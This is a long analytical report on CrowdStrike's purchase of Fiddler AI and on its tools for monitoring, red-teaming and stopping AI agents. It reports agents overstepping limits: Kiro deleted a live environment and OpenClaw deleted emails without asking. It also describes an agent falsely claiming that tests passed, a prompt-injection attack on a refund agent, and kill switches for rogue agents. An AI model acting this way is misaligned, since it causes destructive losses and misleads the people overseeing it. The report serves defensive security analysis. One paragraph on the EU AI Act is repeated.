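| Middle | 950 | 9,990 (1%) | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| Lower | 990 | 49,950 (5%) | 50,940 | 1.9% |

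Moving from the middle row to the bottom row stops 40 more attacks but turns away about 40,000 more honest customers. A furniture shop would be foolish to do this for $89 refunds, though a bank might do it for large transfers if flagged customers only have to confirm the payment by phone. Employees could review the alarms, but at two minutes each, those in the middle row would take 365 hours. It would be cheaper to have a large general model re-examine only the flagged requests, about 1% of the total, where a few seconds' delay matters less.

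False alarms also make agents less useful. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that act in physical settings, as robots do. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks. One guardrail wrongly stopped 2.68% of safe instructions, and the agent then completed 59.20%. Another wrongly stopped 26.76% when it checked the agent's plans, and completion fell to 45.15%. The slowest guardrail made the agent take about 20 times as long.

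### How accurate the models are

Fiddler has published one comparison with competitors, the April 2025 benchmark. It reports F1 scores, which range from 0 to a perfect 1 and combine the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real.

| Task | Fiddler | Amazon Bedrock | Azure AI Content Safety | General or specialised OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Not tested |
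| Toxic text | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 (OpenAI Moderation) |
| Faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 (GPT-4o with Ragas, a testing toolkit) |

Fiddler used public datasets and says none of the examples were in its training data, but it doesn't name the datasets, so nobody else can repeat the test. It also used balanced samples, with as many bad examples as good ones, which greatly affects F1. The hypothetical detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests would have an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced sample but 0.16 on the million requests. The comparison between companies may still hold, but a shop can't use the figures to work out how many of its alarms will be real.

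In a case study of its customer Nielsen, Fiddler claims 99% precision in blocking jailbreaks, meaning that 99% of the blocked prompts really were jailbreak attempts. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 100,000 to reach that precision. The prompts behind the figure probably contained a much higher share of attacks. The figure also doesn't show how many attacks got through.

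Nobody outside Fiddler appears to have published a benchmark of the Centor models. The closest is an October 2026 review on the AWS marketplace by a researcher who tried the guardrails on a tool for analysing digital evidence. The guardrails flagged all her attempts to extract personal information, but she ran no formal benchmark, and she wanted to know which part of a prompt had triggered each flag. Other marketplace reviews deserve less weight. In November one reviewer praised Fiddler AI for intercepting web traffic and compared it with Charles Proxy, apparently confusing it with an unrelated debugging tool called Fiddler.

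Independent tests of similar models give reason for caution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, most of them from public collections of attacks and harmless conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, classifying 85.3% correctly. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on 145 that Young's team wrote for the test, many of which presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research.

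The public prompts, or very similar ones, may have been in the model's training data. But the new prompts were also harder to classify, and some of their labels are debatable. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), which many businesses would want their agent to answer. So 33.8% may understate how well the model performs. Even so, all nine models compared on both sets did worse on the new prompts, and none scored much above 50%.

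Fiddler cites Young's results as a reason to check every trace. The results are a better reason to doubt guardrail models in general, including Fiddler's, because a model that misses most new attacks will still miss them when it checks every trace. Fiddler also notes that the smaller model beat the larger one in two model families, and concludes that small specialised models judge safety better than large general ones. But Young tested only specialised guardrails with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

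Results also depend on what the tester counts as harmful. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on requests that would break particular rules, including requests in 27 categories drawn from the EU's AI Act. Azure's F1 score was 0.04 or lower in all of those categories, and Bedrock's ranged from 0 to 0.65. These products had scored 0.87 and 0.92 on jailbreaks in Fiddler's test. A guardrail tuned to recognise abuse or jailbreaks may miss requests that would break a company's legal obligations or its refund policy.

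*SAFESHIELD* (2026) shows the same trade-off in real systems as the threshold table. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, running on a small Alibaba model, passed every harmless prompt but blocked only 52% of the harmful ones. The Alibaba model alone refused 69% of the harmful prompts. The paper's own system blocked 88% of them but also wrongly blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, the million requests in the earlier example would produce about 105,000 false alarms.

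Fiddler has updated its safety model since its benchmark, and claims that the newer version catches significantly more jailbreaks and raises fewer false alarms on technical jargon and role-play. A business can test this on a few thousand of its own messages, along with attacks written by its engineers. It should separately count the attacks the guardrail misses and the honest customers it turns away, because the two mistakes cause different harm.

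## How Fiddler would fit the Falcon platform

Fiddler has no record of an agent until someone connects it to Fiddler. By contrast, CrowdStrike (2026) said when it launched Falcon Guardian that its sensor runs on hundreds of millions of devices and can detect an AI agent on a device even if nobody planned to monitor that agent.

### What Falcon already does with agents

The Falcon sensor can recognise an AI agent on a laptop much as it recognises a web browser, since both are programs. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told a conference about a Fortune 500 company that turned on this feature in August 2026. The company had approved 300 agents, and the sensor found 18,000 on the first day.

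That figure comes from the seller, and if it counts installations, a few popular coding tools on several thousand laptops could account for most of it. Still, it points to a problem that Fiddler can't solve alone, because a company has to know about an agent before it can add instrumentation to it.

CrowdStrike launched Guardian on 1 September 2026 to succeed Falcon AI Detection and Response (AIDR), which had been on sale since December 2025. The main addition was enforcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Administrators can list the agents allowed to run on their company's machines, and Guardian blocks the rest.

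According to CrowdStrike's product page, Guardian combines three sources of information. The sensor supplies data on processes and files, and network inspection on the endpoint reads what passes between agents and AI models. Guardian also uses hooks, which are points where an agent's program pauses so that other code can examine what it is about to do and possibly block it. The page names five coding tools with hooks that Guardian can use: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor.

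Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and it deletes a folder she needed. The hook can record her prompt and the agent's request to run a delete command. The sensor can record the command starting and its effects on the files. Guardian links these records, so a security analyst can trace the missing folder back to the prompt.

In a blog post on Guardian, CrowdStrike (2026) calls this a "direct causal chain from prompt to runtime behavior and impact". The later part of the chain is well supported, because the operating system records which program started which. The evidence for the earlier part is weaker, because the record shows only that the developer's prompt came before the delete command. The agent may have been following an instruction in a file it read in between.

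CrowdStrike's accounts of which machines Guardian covers don't match. The blog post says it finds agents on Windows, macOS and Linux, but the launch announcement from the same day lists only Windows and macOS. The product page, probably the best guide, still marked Linux and cloud systems as "coming soon" in late November. Linux coverage matters because businesses usually run the agents they build, such as the shop's refund program, on Linux servers. CrowdStrike has also announced AIDR for Cloud, which inspects AI programs running in containers (self-contained software packages) if they use OpenAI's format for calling models.

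Guardian sends its records to Falcon Next-Gen SIEM (security information and event management), a central store where analysts search and correlate security records. An analyst could use it to find out, for example, whether an agent started behaving oddly just after someone logged in to its owner's account from another country. CrowdStrike says in its blog post that agents produce "orders of magnitude more telemetry" than ordinary applications, and that customers don't pay separately to bring Guardian's records into its SIEM.

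The launch announcement adds that competing AI tools have no SIEM. That may be true of many startups, but Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell one, and NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* lists all three among Guardian's main competitors.

Falcon also limits what an agent can access. CrowdStrike's Agentic IdP is an identity provider, a service that checks who is asking for access and issues credentials. It gives each agent its own identity and grants access only for the length of a task. CrowdStrike introduced a related product, Continuous Identity, in June 2026. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Launches Continuous Identity Solution to Police AI Agents* (2026) describes its enforcement as continuous and "risk-aware", which in principle would let the product withdraw an agent's access during a task.

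The newest part is Agent Insider Threat Detection, which CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 4 November. Alspach reports that it flags agents that depart from their normal behaviour and also builds a baseline for the person behind each agent.

Normal behaviour is easier to define for some agents than for others. A refund agent does the same few things all day, but a coding agent may work on a different project every morning, and a new agent has no history. If the software wrongly flagged one agent in 200 each day, the company with 18,000 agents would get 90 daily false alarms. The product page listed these baselines as "coming soon" in late November, so there are no results from customers yet.

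### The AI Kill Switch

In an interview published on 3 September 2026, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, AJ Shipley, said the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect, but that the idea was worth exploring. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026) discloses that CrowdStrike sponsored the broadcast, so he had good reason to mention a kill switch if one existed. CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch two months later.

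Falcon can detect what an agent is doing, but a person has to decide to cut the agent off with the kill switch and later to restore it, according to Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*.

Accounts of what happens next differ. Deutscher writes that administrators can shut down the agent, remove its network access and prevent it from relaunching, and Subin gives a similar description. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the working version can only block an agent's access to its AI models, using a gateway, and that CrowdStrike plans to add termination on the endpoint but has given no date.

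CrowdStrike's product page supports the narrower account, defining the switch as a control that "cuts off access to designated AI models and providers" through a gateway. The broader accounts may combine the switch with other Falcon features. For instance, an administrator can already remove an agent from Guardian's list of permitted programs, which should prevent it from restarting on that machine. But a customer who needs one button that ends the program, disconnects it and keeps it from restarting should ask for a demonstration.

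Cutting off the model stops the refund agent from taking new steps, because its program gets each step from the model's reply. But the program keeps running. A payment request it has already sent will go through, and a script that a coding agent started an hour ago will continue. The switch also can't affect an agent that reaches its model outside the gateway, or one whose model runs on the same laptop as the agent.

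CrowdStrike's executives also describe the switch's precision differently. Shipley told journalists that a person could use it with "surgical precision" or shut down all AI. Daniel Bernard, the chief business officer, told Subin that the choice is "very binary". According to the product page, the switch acts on chosen models and providers, and cutting off agents by type is still to come. If the shop's refund agent and its product-description agent use the same model through the same gateway, blocking that model would stop both.

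CrowdStrike wasn't the first to offer such a switch. In July, JetStream released one that it says halts a single agent in seconds and leaves the others running (JetStream, 2026). JetStream is also a CrowdStrike partner, and CIO Influence lists its gateway among eight products that integrate with Falcon AIDR, along with those of Google Cloud, Databricks and TrueFoundry. The overlap may matter less to CrowdStrike because its own switch can work through other companies' gateways. CrowdStrike also includes its own gateway with Guardian at no extra charge, EconoTimes reports.

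Having a person make the decision keeps a false alarm from shutting down a business's customer service, but it takes time. A refund takes the shop's agent about six seconds, so if an analyst needs ten minutes to read an alert and act on it, a faulty agent could issue about 100 more refunds, worth roughly $9,000 at $89 each. A switch that a person must operate can shorten a run of bad payments, but the shop needs an automatic check, such as the comparison of card numbers, to prevent the first one.

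Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull". The article is mainly about AI that escapes human control, a much harder problem than a faulty refund agent. But a business's agent may also be spread across a laptop, a cloud server and several rented applications. CrowdStrike seems to accept this. In a blog post that Deutscher quotes, Michael Devins, who works on CrowdStrike's product marketing, called the kill switch a "first step" towards containing agents in all those places.

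### Testing, recording and stopping

Under CrowdStrike's plan, Dreadnode would attack an agent before release, Fiddler would record and explain what the agent does in use, and Guardian would stop it if necessary. As of early December 2026, only Guardian of the three was a CrowdStrike product, and Falcon Observe was still planned.

Dreadnode has the more clearly defined role. Its software runs a library of more than 100 attacks and also looks for weaknesses in MCP servers, Deutscher reports. These programs connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Guardian will use Dreadnode's findings to recommend improvements. Alspach reports that Kurtz said the results would also strengthen SafeMind, CrowdStrike's family of security models, and that Dreadnode's team will join the company's Cyber Superintelligence Lab.

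For the shop, a Dreadnode test might hide an instruction in a customer's message and check whether the refund agent sends $890 to a new card. If it does, the developers can fix the payment tool before any customer uses the agent. An engineer who finds a real message in Fiddler's records that fooled the agent could add it to the collection of attacks and run it against every later version. A business could copy such messages across by hand, but a shared product would make it easier to do every time.

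The products don't fit neatly into these stages, since Fiddler also tests agents and blocks text, and Guardian does a good deal of recording as well as blocking. A business that buys all three will have to decide which product's alerts its staff should act on first.

### The finance agent and the code repository

Shipley gave SiliconANGLE an example of how the parts would work together. An employee in finance asks an AI assistant for a report, and while preparing it, the assistant determines that it needs a code repository, where developers keep their software. The employee should never have access to that repository.

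Suppose the report is about product prices, and a spreadsheet the agent has read mentions a pricing script in the repository. The agent asks for access so it can check the script.

| Product | What it would record or do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnode | Before release, try to trick the assistant into fetching source code | CrowdStrike has agreed to buy the company |
| Agentic IdP | Refuse access, because the employee has none | Existing product |
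| Falcon sensor | Record the assistant's process, the files it opened and any attempt to connect to the repository | Existing product |
| Falcon Guardian | Link the employee's prompt and the agent's tool calls to those events | Existing product, for supported agents |
| Agent Insider Threat Detection | Flag that this agent has never sought a repository before | Coming soon |
| AI Kill Switch | Let an analyst cut the assistant off from its model | Available through a gateway |
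| Falcon Observe | Show the steps that led to the request, including the text of the spreadsheet | Planned |

The identity product provides the essential protection. Shipley says an agent can never have more privileges than the person who started it, so the request fails and the source code stays where it is. An analyst probably shouldn't use the kill switch, because a refused request has done no harm and the employee still needs her report.

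Someone should still find out why the agent made the refused request. If the spreadsheet contains an innocent reference to the pricing script, the finance team can delete it or ask a developer for the figures. If an attacker planted an instruction there, the security team has to find out who did it and which other agents have read the same file. The request looks the same in both cases, so the security team can tell them apart only by checking the text the agent read. Fiddler's traces are designed to keep that text.

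Whether Fiddler could record this assistant depends largely on whether the company built or rents it. Guardian may be better placed to record a rented assistant, because it can use hooks in the agents it supports. According to Subin, CrowdStrike also announced an integration with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on 3 November. If an employee uses a popular assistant on a laptop, Guardian might supply most of the explanation without Fiddler.

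The example becomes harder if the employee used to work with the developers and nobody removed her access to the repository when she moved to finance. The agent then requests only access she already has, so a rule based on her privileges lets it in. Limiting access to what the task needs could still stop the agent, but only if someone has specified what a price report requires. Shipley partly accepted this point, calling security a "shared responsibility" and saying that only the customer knows how critical each system is.

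The agent could also do harm within finance. If it opens the payroll file, which the employee may read, and includes her colleagues' salaries in a report for the whole company, the identity product would have no basis for blocking it. Guardian's controls on sensitive data or Fiddler's model for detecting personal data might catch the salaries, if either classifies a table of names and numbers as private.

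### Two records of the same agent

Fiddler records an agent's activity from inside the application, and the Falcon sensor records it from the operating system. The table compares the two in six situations.

| What happens | Fiddler's trace of an instrumented agent | Falcon's record |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent reads an outdated policy | The text of the page | A connection to the document store |
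| A coding agent deletes a folder | The command and the result that the agent received | The command and the deletion |
| An agent says that it ran a program's tests, but it didn't | The agent's claim | No sign of a test program starting |
| An answer contradicts the document it came from | Both texts and a low faithfulness score | Nothing unusual |
| An employee installs an unapproved agent | No trace | The program and who installed it |
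| A rented agent works on its supplier's servers | Only what the supplier reports | At most, the employee's connection to the supplier |

The third row is the best argument for having both. An agent might write "all tests passed" without running any tests. If the agent is well instrumented, its trace should show no tool call for the tests, but an engineer might blame a gap in the instrumentation. If the sensor on the same machine also shows that no test program started, the engineer can be much more confident that the claim is false. This works only if the tests would have run on that machine.

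Neither record helps much with the last row, because a customer can't install the sensor on a supplier's servers either.

Falcon could record much more of the first situation if the shop sent its model calls through CrowdStrike's gateway. The call in which the model decides on the refund includes last year's policy page, so a gateway that stored the full text of that call would have nearly everything the engineer needed. It would miss anything that happened after the last model call, such as whether the email reached the customer.

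This overlap makes it less likely that CrowdStrike needs Fiddler to record what agents do. Guardian already reconstructs supported agents' sessions, from the prompt to the effects on the machine. The gateway can capture text from other agents, and CrowdStrike's SIEM can store the results.

Guardian is much weaker at assessing whether an agent did its job well, which is the purpose of Fiddler's quality scores and custom fields. CrowdStrike designed Guardian's detections to find attacks, dangerous actions and leaks of sensitive data, so they would not flag an agent that gives customers the wrong delivery date.

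The two products overlap most directly in checking prompts. According to NAND Research, CrowdStrike claims that Guardian detects 99% of prompt attacks in under 100 milliseconds, covering more than 200 known techniques. The analysts say independent security teams still need to test such claims against real attacks. Fiddler makes similar claims for its safety model. CrowdStrike has little reason to maintain both, and since it has invested heavily in SafeMind, it is more likely to drop Fiddler's safety model. Fiddler's faithfulness model has no obvious equivalent in Guardian.

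Combining the records would be harder than storing them in one place. Suppose the sensor shows that the shop's refund program contacted the payment service at 10:42:09. The program may be serving 50 customers at once, and three of them may have received refunds in that second. The sensor's record identifies the program but not the customer, so an analyst can't tell which of Fiddler's traces it belongs to. Matching by time would often work for a shop that serves few customers at once, but it would often fail for a business as busy as a bank.

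A reliable link between an agent's trace and Falcon's records needs an identifier that appears in both. This is fairly easy on a laptop, because an agent usually works for one person and starts its own commands, which the operating system records as its child processes. On a server, one long-running program handles many requests, so developers would have to pass the trace's identifier with each action in a form Falcon could read. Many of the agents Fiddler's customers build run on servers. Unless CrowdStrike solves this problem, Falcon Observe and Guardian could end up as separate screens that analysts have to compare manually.

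Combining the records also raises the question of who may read them. Fiddler's traces can contain whole conversations with customers. A software engineer who maintains the refund agent has a reason to read these conversations, but a security analyst looking for stolen passwords usually doesn't. If both kinds of record go into one SIEM, the shop will need separate permissions for the text to avoid exposing customers' messages to many more employees.

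### What CrowdStrike has disclosed about integration

Alspach's and Deutscher's reports on CrowdStrike's announcement give no release date or price for Falcon Observe. In late November, CrowdStrike's Guardian page mentioned neither Fiddler nor Falcon Observe. It is therefore unclear whether Observe will be part of Guardian or sold separately, and whether CrowdStrike will store Fiddler's traces on the same terms as Guardian's records.

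Neither journalist reports a promise to Fiddler's existing customers. A buyer normally takes over the contracts of the company it acquires, so a bank with a year left on its subscription should keep its service for that year. Renewal is less certain, especially for customers who use the older products, because CrowdStrike has described the purchase only in terms of agents. Using Fiddler to detect drift in a lender's credit model involves neither an agent nor a security problem, so the software that does this has no obvious place in Falcon.

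It is also unclear from the two articles whether customers will be able to use Observe without the Falcon sensor. Fiddler's design doesn't require the sensor, and many of its customers presumably use another company's endpoint protection. CrowdStrike could keep selling to them or use Observe to persuade them to switch to Falcon.

The kill switch works through other companies' gateways, and CrowdStrike's partners can connect theirs to Falcon AIDR without customers having to redesign their systems. This suggests CrowdStrike will accept records from outside its own software when doing so brings in customers. But when it launched Guardian, CrowdStrike said that "only a single-sensor, unified architecture" can protect agents everywhere they run. NAND Research expects Guardian to become the default choice for Falcon's customers because using their existing sensor is convenient, and warns that this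 will also make them more dependent on one supplier.

Customers who have installed Fiddler on their own machines to keep their text private may care even more about where the software runs. CrowdStrike describes Falcon as "purpose-built in the cloud". If Observe is available only in the cloud, those customers would have to send their agents' records to CrowdStrike or find another product. Before renewing, they should get a written answer on whether they can run Observe on their own machines.

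## Why CrowdStrike wanted Fiddler, and what it paid for

In the keynote that Alspach reports, Kurtz said CrowdStrike was buying Fiddler because companies need its "flight recorder" to answer regulators and boards. Regulators, unlike boards, usually need a law to demand records, and the obvious one to check is the European Union's AI Act.

Unlike a board, a regulator usually needs a law to rely on when it asks for records, and the obvious one to check is the European Union's AI Act.

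### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's record-keeping duties cover only high-risk systems, such as software that judges people's creditworthiness, prices their life or health insurance, or sorts their job applications. These systems must log events automatically while they run. The company that supplies the system and the business that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, so some of CrowdStrike's American customers may have to comply.

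They don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems, such as a lender's credit model, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

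Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Until the standards appear, no supplier can be sure that its logs will be good enough.

European banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's June report, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). When CrowdStrike announced the Fiddler deal, those banks still had 13 months before the duties on credit models began. Clancy adds that the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot kept its August 2026 date. The furniture shop has to do that for its refund agent if it sells in Europe. The Act probably doesn't require the shop to keep the agent's traces, because refunds aren't on the high-risk list.

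Even a bank could meet the logging duty without Fiddler by storing OpenTelemetry records in an ordinary database or in Falcon's SIEM. If it used Fiddler, it would probably have to turn off sampling, because an inspector is unlikely to accept a log that leaves out nine traces in ten.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them, such as the refusal of a loan. The oldest part of Fiddler's product, which explains the scores of credit models, fits this right best, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention it in its plans for Falcon Observe. CrowdStrike can use the Act as a sales argument in late 2027, but that doesn't explain why it agreed to buy Fiddler in 2026.

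### Agents that went wrong

Boards have more immediate reasons to ask questions. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed human error over access permissions and denied that the AI was at fault.

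The same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said on social media that an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails, although she had told it to ask before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Neither incident involved an attacker. Narrower permissions would probably have kept Amazon's service running, and a stop button that worked remotely would have saved some of Yue's emails. CrowdStrike was already developing both kinds of control without Fiddler. A trace is more useful afterwards, when people dispute what happened. In Amazon's case, a trace could show what the engineers had asked for and at which step the agent chose to delete the environment.

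CrowdStrike's recent growth owes more to fear of AI models that are unusually good at finding security flaws. Vellante (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge*, credits one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, with turning AI security from a future concern into "an immediate buying event". In the quarter ending in July, CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, grew by $333 million. This increase, called net new ARR, was 51% larger than a year earlier. In the next quarter, net new ARR was $419.2 million, up 58% from a year earlier.

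Those customers were mainly worried about attackers who use AI. Their spending shows that security departments have money, but it gives little indication of whether they would pay to find out why a refund agent had read the wrong policy.

### From Pangea to Guardian

Falcon Guardian is better evidence of demand, because businesses buy it to control their own agents. It grew out of CrowdStrike's acquisition of Pangea, a startup that checked the text going into and out of AI models. CrowdStrike (2025) agreed to the deal in September 2025, reportedly for $260 million. Enterprise AI World's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Secure Enterprise AI Development and Usage* describes the deal's aim as completing AI Detection and Response, Guardian's predecessor. CrowdStrike (2025) put that product on general sale in December.

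Kurtz said with the 23 November results that Guardian's ARR had passed $100 million "in its first year", in a statement quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Guardian itself was less than three months old, so he was presumably counting from the launch of AI Detection and Response.

That is fast growth, though $100 million is only 1.6% of CrowdStrike's total ARR of $6.26 billion. The $100 million also depends on how CrowdStrike divides its contracts among products. Many customers buy through Falcon Flex, under which they commit to spend a certain sum and then choose products. If a customer adds Guardian to a $5 million commitment, CrowdStrike has to decide how much of the $5 million to attribute to Guardian, and Kurtz didn't explain how it does that.

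Pangea, which CrowdStrike bought for $260 million, did not produce Guardian's $100 million in annual sales alone. Guardian also depends on the Falcon sensor and on a sales force that already knew the customers. Its sales are therefore better evidence that CrowdStrike can quickly sell a young company's software to people who already use Falcon than that Pangea was a superb deal.

CrowdStrike may find Falcon Observe harder to sell that way. Guardian's buyers are security departments, which CrowdStrike has served for years. The engineers who build agents need Fiddler's traces most, and they may have their own budget and a tool they already like.

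Kurtz evidently wants to reach beyond security departments. In a post on X that Otto quotes, he contrasted decades of keeping adversaries out with "the bigger opportunity" of safety, by which he meant letting AI work at full speed inside a business with a human in control. He also argued that companies will use more agents once they are certain they can stop them. That argument serves CrowdStrike's interests, because more agents would give it more to protect, but it is plausible, since a shop that can't stop its refund agent would be foolish to give it a larger budget.

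### Why buy instead of build

CrowdStrike didn't need to buy a company to record agents' activity, because Guardian and its gateway already capture much of it. The reported price of Fiddler would pay 200 engineers $400,000 a year each for five years. They could surely build a trace viewer in that time, so CrowdStrike must have wanted something else as well.

CrowdStrike most likely wanted Fiddler because buying a company lets it release products sooner than building the technology itself. It began selling AI Detection and Response three months after agreeing to buy Pangea. In January 2026 it agreed to buy SGNL, whose software grants and withdraws access as risks change (CrowdStrike, 2026), reportedly for $740 million. Five months later it introduced Continuous Identity, a product based on the same idea.

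Observe may arrive even sooner. Otto writes that "both products" should be generally available in the quarter ending on 31 January 2027. He appears to mean the ones based on Fiddler and Dreadnode, although the sentence follows a passage about Guardian. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchases in that quarter, so its engineers would have little time to combine Fiddler's software with Falcon. The first version of Observe would then be mostly Fiddler's existing product under a new name. That would be a reasonable start, but a customer who buys it in February would be unlikely to see an agent's trace and the sensor's records in a single view.

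Fiddler also brings customers. It lists large businesses such as Mastercard and AIG, some of which CrowdStrike may already protect. In those cases, CrowdStrike would gain a second department as a customer, perhaps a data-science team that has never dealt with a security supplier. Fiddler's recent collaboration with the chipmaker AMD could also help it reach new buyers by putting the software in front of people who are choosing hardware for AI.

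Fiddler's employees are harder to replace than its code because they have spent years learning how customers judge whether a model's work is good. CrowdStrike's own engineers have rarely had to work that out.

CrowdStrike probably wanted the scoring models less, because it already has its own checks on prompts and could use a general language model to judge faithfulness, though more slowly.

CrowdStrike may also have worried that a rival would buy Fiddler first, since many similar startups had already been acquired. Neither company has said this, so it is only an inference.

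### Are the two markets merging?

If Gade is right that AI security and observability are converging, companies in one market should be buying companies in the other. The table lists some of the larger or more relevant deals of 2025 and early 2026. Prices marked "reported" come from the press, and the others come from the buyers.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | What it sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
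| March 2025 | CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing | Weights & Biases | Records of how models are trained and how agents behave | $1.7 billion, reported |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks, security | Protect AI | Security testing and protection for AI models | $650 million to $700 million, reported |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne, security | Prompt Security | Checks on employees' use of AI | About $250 million, reported |
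| September 2025 | Check Point, security | Lakera | Guardrails against prompt injection | About $300 million, reported |
| November 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Chronosphere | Observability for ordinary software | $3.35 billion |
| January 2026 | ClickHouse, databases | Langfuse | Traces of AI agents | Not published |
| February 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Control of agents and other software on endpoints | About $400 million, reported |
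| April 2026 | Cisco, networking and security | Galileo | Observability for AI agents | Not published |

Most of these deals don't support Gade's claim. Check Point was already a security company when it bought Lakera, another security product. ClickHouse already stored records for observability tools, so Langfuse was a natural addition that had little to do with attackers.

The Chronosphere and Galileo deals do support him. Palo Alto Networks paid five times as much for Chronosphere as it reportedly paid for Protect AI, and Chronosphere's customers used it mainly to keep websites and applications running. Cisco had already completed its $28 billion purchase of Splunk, which sells both a SIEM and observability software, in 2024. Buying Galileo gave Cisco a product much like Fiddler's.

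Three large security suppliers, including CrowdStrike, have decided to own observability software. It is less clear whether their customers want to buy it from them. Splunk has sold products to both security teams and engineers for years, but the products are separate, with different screens and often different buyers. A business may be happy to buy both from one supplier without anyone using them together.

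Companies can also connect the two without merging. CrowdStrike has a partnership with Dynatrace, an observability company, and Baystreet.ca's *CrowdStrike, Dynatrace Team up on Legacy Deal* describes three integrations between their platforms. These let an analyst move from a security alert to the affected application's performance records, while each company keeps its own customers. CrowdStrike evidently thought this wasn't enough for AI agents. It now has to persuade Dynatrace, or at least its customers, that Observe won't compete with their existing tools.

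### What the price implies

Nobody outside the companies can say whether $400 million was a good price, because Fiddler doesn't publish its revenue. Fiddler says it more than quadrupled revenue in 18 months, which implies growth of at least 150% a year. But that could mean growing from about $2 million to $8 million or from about $10 million to $40 million, and the first is much easier.

Investors often compare software companies by dividing price by annual recurring revenue (ARR). The next table shows how much ARR Fiddler would need for its price-to-ARR multiple to match those paid for three other companies.

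| Company | Value | ARR | Value ÷ ARR | Fiddler's ARR at the same multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, on the stock market in November 2026 | $234.9 billion | $6.26 billion | 38 | $11 million |
| Chronosphere, when Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy it | $3.35 billion | $160 million | 21 | $19 million |
| Zscaler, when CrowdStrike agreed to buy it | $43.9 billion | About $3.7 billion | 12 | $34 million |

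The Zscaler figure is an estimate. Kerravala (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization* that the combined company should start with more than $10 billion of ARR, and subtracting CrowdStrike's share leaves about $3.7 billion.

Chronosphere, also a fast-growing observability startup, is the most useful comparison. If Fiddler's ARR is near $20 million, CrowdStrike paid a similar multiple of ARR. At an ARR of only $5 million, it paid 80 times ARR, mostly for people, technology and time saved.

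CrowdStrike's high valuation makes such purchases easier to justify. If Observe eventually adds $11 million of ARR, and investors value it as highly as the rest of CrowdStrike's ARR, the company's market value would rise by about the price it paid. Guardian added about nine times that much ARR within a year. The calculation leaves out the cost of running and selling Observe, and it fails if investors start to value CrowdStrike's ARR less highly, but it shows how little Observe has to sell before the deal looks sensible to shareholders.

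Fiddler's investors probably made a good but not huge return. The price is about four times the $100 million Fiddler had raised. Protect AI sold for at least six times its roughly $108 million in funding, and Prompt Security for about 11 times its $23 million. Those companies were younger and had spent less, while Fiddler had employed engineers since 2018, and for much of that time they built tools for predictive models. Each investor's return depends on what they paid for their shares, which Fiddler hasn't published.

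CrowdStrike can easily afford the deal, since even the two startups together would use only about 9% of its cash.

The part of the price that CrowdStrike pays in shares will probably get less attention. If employees must stay to earn their shares, accountants treat the cost as pay and spread it over the years of service. CrowdStrike leaves share-based pay out of the adjusted profit that it emphasises to investors. In *Crwd rallies on $43.9 billion Zscaler deal, Q3 beats*, Walsh (2026) reports adjusted operating income of $405.5 million for the quarter ending in October, and an operating loss of $0.8 million under standard accounting rules. Share-based pay of $371.8 million, a figure from 24/7 Wall St., accounts for most of the difference. The standard figures therefore show more of what Fiddler cost, because they include any shares treated as pay.

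### Doubts about relying on one supplier

Analysts have written much more about CrowdStrike's general strategy, and about Zscaler, than about Fiddler. Their main worries apply to all three.

Vellante warns that each product a customer moves to Falcon gives Falcon more data but also more authority to act, which widens the "blast radius" if something goes wrong. CrowdStrike's customers saw such a failure in July 2024, when a faulty update to the Falcon sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world.

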